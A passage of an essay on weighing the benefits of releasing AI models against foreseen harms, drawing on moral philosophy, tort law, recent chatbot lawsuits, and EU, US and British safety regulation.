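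Developers could measure the benefits of a model more easily than they do now. A company with a waiting list could give the model to a randomly chosen half of the applicants and compare the two halves after three months. This would not measure most misuse, because the victims are not on the waiting list and attackers do not report their results. Developers would probably end up with good evidence about time saved and poor evidence about rare disasters, so they should be careful not to treat the harm as small just because it is hard to measure.

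### Who gains and who loses

Suppose, though, that somebody produced reliable figures. A country has 100 million people, and 90 million of them use a new model, which is worth $50 a year to each user. The model also helps attackers, so everyone in the country faces an extra one-in-a-million chance of being killed each year. At $8 million per death, that risk is worth $8 to each person:

| | People | Gain each | Risk each | Net each |
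|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 90 million | $50 | $8 | +$42 |
| Non-users | 10 million | $0 | $8 | −$8 |

The total gain is $4.5 billion, and the expected harm, 100 deaths, is valued at $800 million. The release passes a cost-benefit test by $3.7 billion, even though it makes ten million non-users worse off. Economists sometimes defend such a result by saying that the winners could compensate the losers, which here would take $80 million, about 2% of the net gain. But the non-users remain worse off unless someone actually pays them. In reality some of them would benefit indirectly, perhaps from a drug that scientists discovered with the model, and the developer would have to show that this was likely.

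The non-users have not agreed to the risk either. The comparisons in Axios differ on consent: a passenger can refuse to board a plane and a patient can refuse a drug, while people who live near a reactor can only move away. We cannot require everyone's consent to every risk, since a single objector could then stop a town from building a road. But road users mostly impose similar risks on each other, while someone who never uses the model bears a risk from its developer and imposes none in return. That makes the lack of consent more serious and strengthens the case for giving such people a say through public rules.

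A bank can refund money lost to fraud, but some harms, such as death, cannot be undone. When a model might cause permanent harm and its developer expects to learn more about the risk soon, waiting has a value that a simple total of harms and benefits leaves out, because the developer can still release the model later if the danger turns out to be small.

But waiting can also do permanent harm. If a model would make a cancer drug available six months sooner, delaying the model means that some patients the drug could have saved will die. Irreversibility favours waiting only when people can still get most of the benefit later, as they usually can with an office assistant or a video generator.

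### Each person's prospects, or the losses of the victims?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so enough small gains can outweigh any number of deaths. Contractualists reject this. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, so a million people who would each lose $50 cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's life.

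Contractualists disagree about how to judge risks. Some, including Johann Frick, judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view). Others judge it by the losses of the people who are eventually harmed (the *ex post* view). Scanlon leaned towards the *ex post* view in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*.

Suppose everyone in the country uses the model. Before the year begins, each person can expect to be $42 better off, so on the *ex ante* view nobody has a complaint. By the end of the year, about 100 people will probably have died. On the *ex post* view, each of them has lost their life so that others could gain $50, and no one who gained has a claim of comparable weight.

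The two views also differ on safeguards. A filter might prevent half of the deaths but block enough harmless requests to cost each user $5 a year. If the reduction in risk is worth only $4 to each person, everyone's prospects are $1 better without the filter. The *ex ante* view therefore allows the developer to leave it out, but the *ex post* view requires it, because $5 is a trivial loss compared with the life of any of the 50 people it would save.

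The best argument for the *ex ante* view is that we all accept small risks for modest gains, as when we drive to the cinema. It would be odd to forbid a developer to offer everyone a gamble that each of them would sensibly accept. The *ex post* view seems to forbid too much, since we know that a motorway or an airline will eventually kill somebody. Defenders of the *ex post* view can reply that giving up all such activities would be a much heavier loss for each of us than missing a film, and that victims can demand only reasonable care.

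The *ex ante* view, however, makes the permissibility of a release depend on whether the developer knows who will die. If the developer learned the names of the 100 victims in January, those people would face certain death for the sake of $50, and the view would condemn the release. It is hard to see why not knowing the names should make the same deaths acceptable. The view might also give a developer a reason to avoid finding out which of its customers were most vulnerable.

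Neither view has won general agreement. The *ex ante* view is more permissive, but it helps developers less than it first appears to, because a release must be acceptable from every person's position. Once the ten million non-users are back in the example, each of them can complain about bearing a risk that brings them no benefit. The filter would cost each user $1 on balance and save each non-user $4, so the non-users would have the stronger complaint if the developer left it out. Both contractualist views would require the filter, even though it would fail a cost-benefit test because it costs users $450 million and saves 50 lives, worth $400 million.

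Catastrophes are a problem for both the *ex ante* and *ex post* views. A one-in-a-million chance of an attack that killed the whole population would expose each person to the same one-in-a-million risk as a harm that killed about 100 people each year, so the *ex ante* view treats the two cases alike. The *ex post* view may even be more lenient about the attack, because there will almost certainly be no victims to complain. Most people would consider the attack worse, since nobody would survive to rebuild the country. A contractualist who agrees has to explain why losing the country matters beyond the harm to each person who dies.

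## What do the law and other hazardous industries require?

Philosophers still disagree about how to weigh a few deaths against small gains for millions of people. Judges and safety regulators have had to decide such cases anyway, and some of the rules they use are more than 50 years old.

### When foresight counts as intent

Tort law, under which injured people claim compensation, defines intention more broadly than the principle of double effect does. In 1951 a five-year-old boy in Washington state, Brian Dailey, moved a garden chair as Ruth Garratt was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. The state's supreme court held that even if Dailey had not wanted to hurt her, he could be liable for battery if he knew with "substantial certainty" that she would try to sit where the chair had been. For nearly certain harms, this standard is much the same as Sidgwick's proposal.

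Taken literally, the rule would make most large companies intentional wrongdoers. With a million people using GPT-5.6, OpenAI could be practically certain that some replies would break its harassment policy. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, therefore recommends in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* that the rule apply only when someone is nearly certain of harming a particular person, or a member of a small group in one place. Under this limit, a knife maker who knows that some customers will cut themselves does not intend their injuries.

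This limit seems right, because a company should not become an intentional wrongdoer merely by growing. Under it, a forecast of harm to unknown people will not normally make the harm intentional in law. That could change after release if staff learn through monitoring that a user has said when he will attack his sister. The possible victim is then a particular person, although a threat in a chat rarely makes an attack nearly certain.

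### The price of a precaution

Most claims about foreseen harm therefore depend on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If the precaution would make the harm less likely but not eliminate the risk, the right-hand side should be the expected loss the precaution would prevent.

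The invented voice-copying company expected 500 frauds at $4,000 each, a loss of $2 million. A consent check would have cost $20,000 and prevented half of them. Suppose that the company could also pay staff to review suspicious recordings, which would cost $800,000 and prevent half of the 250 frauds that remained:

| Precaution | Burden | Expected loss prevented | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
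| Consent check | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Staff review, added to the check | $800,000 | $500,000 | No |

A company that installed the check but not the review would have taken reasonable care by this formula, and 250 people would still lose their savings without compensation. The burden also includes customers' losses. If the check locked out 100 patients who can no longer speak clearly, and each lost $10,000 worth of benefit, the total burden would be $1.02 million and the company could leave out the check.

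In practice, judges usually tell jurors to consider what a "reasonable person" would have done instead of giving them a formula. A victim must also show that the company owed them a duty and that its carelessness caused the loss. American courts are often reluctant to find a duty to prevent other people's crimes, or to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, so the fraud victims might recover nothing.

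The threat of a lawsuit also gives a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion, for example, could not pay for a pandemic that cost $20 trillion.

Negligence law also gives AI developers a reason to avoid testing their systems, as Rane describes in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. Ordinary people cannot easily predict how an AI system will misbehave, because its mistakes are often unlike human ones. Its developer could find out by testing, but the results might later help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew about the risk. Courts reduce this problem by also asking what the developer *should* have known, though that is hard to establish when nobody has run the tests.

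Rane proposes that courts presume AI is less predictable than people and unsuitable for decisions that could seriously hurt someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing thorough analyses of the system's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of its real uses. A developer's ignorance of how its system behaves would then count against it. The proposal works better for a hiring tool than for a general-purpose chatbot, since nobody can list everything that people will do with a chatbot, but it would at least reward developers for investigating how their systems behave.

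### Safer designs and foreseeable misuse

Under strict product liability, a seller can be liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The *Restatement* treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product not reasonably safe. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot might argue that the company could have made it end conversations about suicide methods or turned off its memory for teenagers.

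California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. They can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This is probably the closest American tort law comes to making a developer prove proportionality, although it applies only after somebody has been hurt.

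Manufacturers also have to allow for foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair should not collapse when they do. Rane cites a recent case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury found the driver mostly at fault but still held Tesla one-third responsible. Juries can divide responsibility when both the manufacturer and the user could have prevented the harm. Courts are usually more cautious about holding the manufacturer liable when the misuse is a deliberate crime.

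### How courts have treated chatbots

Strict product liability applies only to products, so courts first had to consider whether a chatbot is one. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the chatbot company Character.AI's app as a product and allowed a case against the company and Google to proceed. According to Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), the case concerned Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Futurism reports that Conway also thought the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", which would have given them a constitutional defence. She dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

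Conway ruled only that the case could go ahead, so Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* overstates the ruling by calling it a "complete game-changer". Character.AI then agreed to settle the case, as Tech Justice Law Project's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) records, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

Social media cases have had results similar to Conway's ruling. The law firm McGuireWoods describes a March 2025 decision in which a federal court judged whether software was a product by how it functions, not by whether it is tangible. A year later, a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's addiction to social media. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* explains that her lawyers attacked the services' design, not their content. This helped them avoid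 Section 230, a law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Conway did not address whether Section 230 protects chatbots.

The Raine family's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The family argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courthouse News reports similar claims in the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on December 1, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable for any of these deaths.

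In 2025 Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a defamation case against OpenAI in a Georgia court over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* notes that the court stressed OpenAI's repeated disclaimers and the user's obligation to check what the chatbot wrote. Such warnings make sense for a journalist who can look up the facts, but they would do much less to help a teenager in crisis.

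Another case concerns what a developer must foresee about a particular user. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Any chatbot company can foresee that some users will plan violence, so a court will probably have to decide how much OpenAI knew, or should have known, about this user.

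The state attorneys general have chosen a case that is easier to prove, since they may be able to show that OpenAI misled the public about safety without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. A company that publishes the harms it expects is better protected against claims that it misled the public than one that only advertises safety, if its advertising matches its system cards.

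Some legislators and campaigners want clearer duties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for both the makers and users of advanced models when people misuse them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that the law should impose a duty of care on chatbot companies instead of relying on their voluntary commitments.

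### The EU's Code of Practice

Lawsuits come after the harm, but the European Union's AI Act imposes duties before release on companies whose models pose a "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models. These companies can comply by following the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, and those that do not sign it must comply in some other way. The code's lead drafters wrote its *Safety & Security Chapter* with only 5 to 15 companies in mind.

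The Code always covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. For each of them, a developer has to:

1. define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached
2. explain how it will use these levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that is good enough
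3. apply them with a safety margin
4. go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable

The developer must confirm the framework containing these criteria at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It can revise the criteria later, but it must record how and why. These rules make it harder to choose a limit to fit the results, which was the danger for the voice-copying company.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes an example of such a level for cyberattacks, which begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose a new model solves six-hour challenges at that rate. If past tests captured only two-thirds of what models later proved able to do, the new model may be able to solve nine-hour challenges, and a developer that applied a proper margin would treat the level as reached.

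The developer must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report containing a detailed justification for accepting the risk, an account of how it made the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The last requirement is especially useful because a company that relies on its model being too weak to cause a catastrophe must write down what would invalidate that argument, and must update the report when it happens.

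The Code requires a justification but lets the developer propose what level of risk is acceptable. METR based its example mainly on the Code, but warned that the example might not fully comply and wrote that it did not believe the example "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The Code's rules for accepting risk do not require evidence of benefits. The Code also accepts the marginal argument in one case, exempting a developer from its rules on protecting a model from theft if a more capable model is already available as open weights. This exception is reasonable because a thief would gain little.

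The Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A regulator can therefore reject a developer's reasoning, which no reviewer chosen by the developer can do. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit.

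### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework that, in the words METR quotes, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" subjects such as using recognised standards. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

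Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though the law does not set a level of safety. This makes voluntary promises partly enforceable. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to make those promises vague, because a commitment to take "appropriate" measures is hard to break.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made proportionality a legal condition of release by forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law will require developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

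The US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is applying its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices to AI companies, as it has no special AI law to enforce. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

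The legal test for an unfair practice is close to the moral one. The agency must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A developer that has never written down the benefits of a practice may struggle to argue that they outweigh the injury. An investigation does not mean that either company did anything wrong.

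| Rule | Disclosure | Justification | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Mostly to the AI Office | Detailed, before release | Proposed by the developer |
| SB 53 | Public | A summary of the risk assessment | None, but developers must follow their own framework |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public | Much like SB 53 | None, after the governor's changes |
| FTC's general powers | When the agency investigates | In answer to an investigation | No unfair practices |

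### Drugs: prove that it works

Drug companies must prove more than any of these rules require. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works for a stated use, and show that its benefits for that use outweigh its risks. The company pays for the trials, but the agency's scientists examine the data and the agency decides whether to approve the drug.

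Thalidomide shows why the burden of proof matters. When its American distributor applied for approval in 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better safety data. Neither she nor the company knew that the drug harmed unborn children. Because the company had to prove the drug safe before selling it, her doubts were enough to keep it off the American market until doctors elsewhere discovered the damage. If Kelsey had been required to prove harm, the drug would probably have been approved. In 1962, Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs were effective.

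Trials still miss rare and delayed harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial develops a certain side effect, a rule of thumb lets researchers conclude only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people will get it. Regulators therefore collect reports of side effects after approval and can change the label or withdraw the drug. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

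Drug approval is an imperfect comparison because the harm from a model can depend on hostile people finding new ways to misuse it, unlike a drug's effect on the body. The FDA also approves a drug for named conditions, whereas people use a chatbot for almost anything. But a developer could run controlled trials of some uses. For example, before advertising a model as a source of support for lonely people, it could compare users with a control group over six months.

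### Radiation: count the total dose

Radiation protection deals with many sources that each add a small risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends three principles, which many countries have written into law.

- **Justification:** a new source of exposure must do more good than harm.
- **Optimisation:** the people responsible must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
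- **Dose limits:** even a beneficial and well-run practice may not expose anyone beyond a fixed amount. For the public this is 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources, excluding medical treatment and natural background radiation.

Because regulators ask first whether an activity is worthwhile, a company cannot avoid that question by adding safeguards. International standards, for instance, rule out adding radioactive material to toys and jewellery, however small the dose. The government or its regulator makes this judgement, rather than the people who will profit. In Britain, a minister decides whether a new kind of practice is justified.

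Dose limits also address the problem of the five companies that each claimed to add only 0.1 percentage points of risk. The public limit covers the total dose, and regulators set a lower ceiling for each source, which in Britain is 0.3 millisieverts for a new one. Five new sources could still give the same person 1.5 millisieverts, so regulators also have to check the sum.

A hospital can use a badge to measure a radiation dose in millisieverts, but no unit or device measures a person's share of the risk from other people's chatbots. As in radiation protection, though, someone other than the companies that create the risks should add them up.

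### British industry: reduce the risk until it costs too much

British employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". A court explained this phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by falling rock. It ruled that the mine's owner could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Engineers usually call the goal ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

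This demands more than Hand's formula. In a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station, British regulators suggested that companies should spend up to twice the value of the harm prevented when the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times when it is high. The voice-copying company's staff review cost $800,000 and prevented $500,000 of losses. British safety law covers injuries, not fraud, but under a factor of two the company would have to spend up to $1 million to prevent those losses, so it would have to pay for the review.

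Under guidelines from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an industry should not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000. The regulator generally regards a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as acceptable without further action. For risks between those levels, the company has to show that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

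Under these limits on each person's risk, as under the contractualist views, a catastrophe is no worse than scattered deaths. British nuclear regulators therefore have a separate target for large accidents. The yearly chance that an accident at a site eventually kills 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000, and preferably below 1 in 10 million. By comparison, under the break-even calculation, a release worth $10 billion would have been acceptable even with a 1 in 2,000 chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19. If that risk were spread over one year, it would be 50 times the nuclear limit, and the event would kill far more than 100 people.

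The operator of a nuclear site must make the argument for safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can refuse permission to go ahead. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* similarly requires the document that sets out a customer's needs for a new system to include the safety targets the system must meet for acceptance. The ministry also makes individuals, called duty holders, responsible for the safe operation of anything that might pose a significant risk to life. AI developers could copy this practice with little effort by naming the person who accepted each risk.

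| Field | What the company must show | Who decides | Fixed limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The drug works, and its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use | The drug regulator | No |
| Radiation | The practice does more good than harm, and doses are as low as reasonably achievable | The government or its regulator | Yes, on each person's total dose |
| British nuclear sites | Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | The nuclear regulator, after the operator makes its case | Targets for individual deaths and large accidents |

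### Safety cases for AI

Several researchers want AI developers to write safety cases, as nuclear operators do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), describes four arguments an AI developer might make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Anthropic and OpenAI already rely mostly on the first two.

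Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help novices make a toxin. In a safety case, the developer would divide this claim into smaller ones: filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, all public traffic passes through the filters, and thieves cannot copy the model. If Anthropic had needed to support the second claim, it might have noticed sooner that its filters did not cover its contractors' conversations.

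The main objection is that a general-purpose model has no single stated use. A nuclear operator knows where its reactor is and what it does, while a model may be helping a hospital and a hacker at the same time. Developers can answer by limiting each case to one kind of harm and one form of release. A case for a filtered model on the company's servers, for example, would not cover open weights. Developers would also have to write a new case if they gave the model a new tool or opened it to a wider group of users. This approach misses harms that nobody thought of, as does every other method of assessing harms in advance.

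A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise that misses real dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the dangers that destroyed it. An AI company that has already announced a launch date faces the same temptation to assume its model is safe. The best protection is to have someone outside the team that wrote the safety case try to prove it wrong.

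### Numerical risk thresholds

Another proposal is to set a numerical limit on risk in advance, as nuclear regulators do. A developer might promise not to release a model that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. Unlike a promise to keep risk "low", such a limit would mean the same thing from one year to the next.

Critics reply that nobody can measure the risk well enough. Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas AI developers have to guess how many people want to build a weapon. The upper end of Anthropic's risk estimate for a new biological weapon is 400 times the lower end. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade would fall inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether the risk is above or below the limit.

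*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a sensible compromise in which companies set limits on risk, use them to work out which abilities would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities when deciding about a release. Setting a risk limit still matters, because the company then has to explain why it drew the line at one ability and not a more dangerous one. When the range of a risk estimate includes the limit, the company could use the pessimistic end, much as the EU Code's safety margin suggests, which would give it a reason to pay for research that narrows the range.

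### Independent review before release

Safety cases and numerical limits are easier to trust if someone other than the developer checks them before release. Under the EU Code, developers should generally use independent outside evaluators and should not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the developer makes the first decision to release, and the evaluators cannot veto it.

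The usual objection to requiring approval before release is the delay. The FDA's standard review of a new drug takes about ten months, which is longer than many AI models remain their developer's best. A review that long would keep useful models from patients and researchers, and a model could be out of date before it was approved.

Reviews do not have to take that long. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra and delivered its final report in under three weeks, although it looked only at biological risks. The FDA took three weeks to authorise Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, based on a trial of about 44,000 people. It was able to move quickly because it had agreed beforehand what evidence it would need and assigned many staff to the review. A reviewer of AI models could do the same for the few models that cross a danger threshold and let the rest through without a full review. However,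 with 36 evaluators for the whole European market, a backlog might soon build up even if each review were short.
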